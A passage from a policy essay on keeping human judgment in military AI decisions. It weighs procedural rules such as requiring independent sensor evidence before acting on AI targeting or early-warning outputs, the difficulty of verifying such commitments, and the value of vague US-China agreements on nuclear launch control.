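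A strict ban on AI that materially influences decisions could also make some decisions worse. It would remove software that nominated a school as a target, along with an AI that compared targets with public maps and warned an officer about the school. A narrower rule could ban recommendations to attack but allow warnings against attacking. That would be much safer for civilians, though officers might come to treat the lack of a warning as permission.

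A procedural rule sets conditions under which a human could reach a different answer from the software and leaves the rest to the human, without trying to measure influence. In the early-warning case, independent evidence would make the greatest difference. Suppose a radar with its own data and software would detect a real attack 95% of the time and would show a false track during 1% of the satellite system's false alarms. On the warning alone, the odds that the attack is real are 97 to 3. If the radar shows nothing, the chance falls to 62%. If it shows missiles, the chance rises above 99.9%. A leader with the 91% threshold would launch on the warning alone but wait if the radar showed nothing.

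The radar can serve as a check on the warning system only if the system hasn't already used its data. Military software increasingly combines every available source into one estimate, which usually improves the estimate but leaves no separate source to check it against. A procedural rule might therefore have to withhold one source from the AI, and commanders would object that this made their best system slightly worse.

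Armies can follow a procedure on paper while defeating its purpose. The independent source may rely on the same satellite as the original report, the official may wait for the timer to run out without reading the file, and the alternatives may be hopeless. Experiments on what makes people check advice suggest that waiting periods alone would achieve little. But each evasion leaves evidence that an inspector can look for, such as two reports with the same origin or a file that nobody opened.

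How much harm a delay does depends on how much time there is. Asking for separate evidence on a building that has been in a database for years does little harm, and a search of public maps might have saved the school in Minab. A leader facing a missile attack can't spend an hour on procedure, but officials can decide in peacetime which sensors must agree before anyone proposes a launch, and they can make "wait" a permanent option on the screen.

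Gillibrand's bill comes closest to this approach. It requires logs, testing and the practical ability to override the system. But its list of what the accountable person must have doesn't include a minimum time to decide, evidence from outside the system or real alternatives. An officer could have everything on that list and still see only a single target with a score and a button.

Clark points out that traditional planning had some of these protections without a rule, because many planners with different expertise worked on each operation and checked one another. A procedural rule would restore by law some of the protection that armies lose when software replaces their staff. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports oversight by Congress but worries that lawmakers will be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improves. This risk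 is a reason to put minimum times and error rates in regulations, which are easier to change, and to keep the requirement for independent evidence in the law.

### Why nobody outside can check

Arms-control agreements have often limited things that inspectors can count, such as missiles and silos. Inspectors can't check a ban on a use of AI this way, because the same model serves permitted and forbidden uses. An inspector who found Claude on a military server could not tell from its presence whether it was summarising maintenance reports or ranking targets. The White House memorandum calls for making the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff, so inspectors should expect to find one nearly everywhere.

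Inspecting the equipment also doesn't confirm that humans will make the decisions. Operators could switch a command system, like a Patriot battery, from advising to acting by itself by changing its settings. Inspectors might see a required approval step one day, and operators could turn it off the next.

Outsiders also can't tell a considered approval from a perfunctory one. A foreign intelligence service might learn that a leader received a warning at 10:04 and gave an order at 10:09. The leader may have spent those five minutes questioning the evidence or looking up how to give the order. The counterfactual test can't settle which, because nobody can run it on a decision that a country hopes never to make. Exercises are the nearest substitute, but a leader who knows that no missiles will fly may behave differently.

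The records that would answer the question are among a government's most secret. To show that a leader had independent evidence, a country would have to reveal which sensors it has and what they can miss. An enemy could use that information to hide an attack or fake one. A log of response times would show how quickly the country can retaliate. Even an honest government with a good procedure would therefore have strong reasons not to prove that the procedure is good.

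A country could commit to a log without publishing it by giving the other side a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry. If it later released the log, the other side could confirm that nobody had changed those entries. However, the fingerprints wouldn't show that the log was complete or accurate.

Checking is easier within a country. Congress can see classified records, and the Senate committee's draft would create a database of failures and near misses. The draft would also give the Pentagon's testing office more to check, although Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Gillibrand's bill would require makers of the most advanced models to report some serious problems to the Pentagon within 72 hours and others within a week. These reports would cover problems such as theft, tampering and unexpected model behaviour, but not whether an officer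 read the file.

### The case for a vague commitment

The two governments' commitments can still have value even though neither can check the other and neither has defined its terms, partly because each side has its own reasons to keep the most basic promise. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine gives up the most important power of the office and risks destroying the country through a software error. Verification matters most when a country has much to gain from cheating, and here it has fairly little to gain. The exception is a country that fears an attack could kill its leaders, which may want an automatic system that can retaliate without them.

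The vague wording also made agreement easier. If Biden and Xi had tried to define "control", officials would have had to discuss how warnings reach each leader and how long the leader has to respond. Neither government would have disclosed that at a summit. Both could accept a short sentence about the launch order without revealing those details.

A commitment can also influence arguments inside a government. An officer who opposes a plan to automate retaliation can point out that the president has already promised the opposite. The promise doesn't have to be precise, because the plan would obviously breach it. It does need to be in writing, which is one reason to think the 2024 statement may prove more useful than the 2026 understanding. Bessent has given more than one version of the 2026 understanding, so an officer who cited it would first have to explain which version they meant.

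Vague wording can be backed by specific requirements later. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" still has no clear definition, but the Pentagon attached testing requirements and two rounds of senior approval to it. In 2026, senators used the same phrase to propose specific requirements for supervision, manual control and records, without first having to argue for the principle.

A vague commitment risks making people think the problem is solved. The early-warning case satisfies both agreements between the United States and China, and officials in both countries could truthfully say that a human was in control or involved. If this persuades them to stop asking what the leader can see, how the warning system filters its data and who wrote the three options, the commitment will have left humans with less control over the decision than they might otherwise have had.

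It would be useful for the two governments to agree next on one procedural detail that reveals little. For example, each could promise never to launch on a warning from a single type of sensor. Neither could prove it was keeping the promise. But if an officer on either side received a warning from one satellite system while the radar showed nothing, they would know that an order to launch would break the promise.
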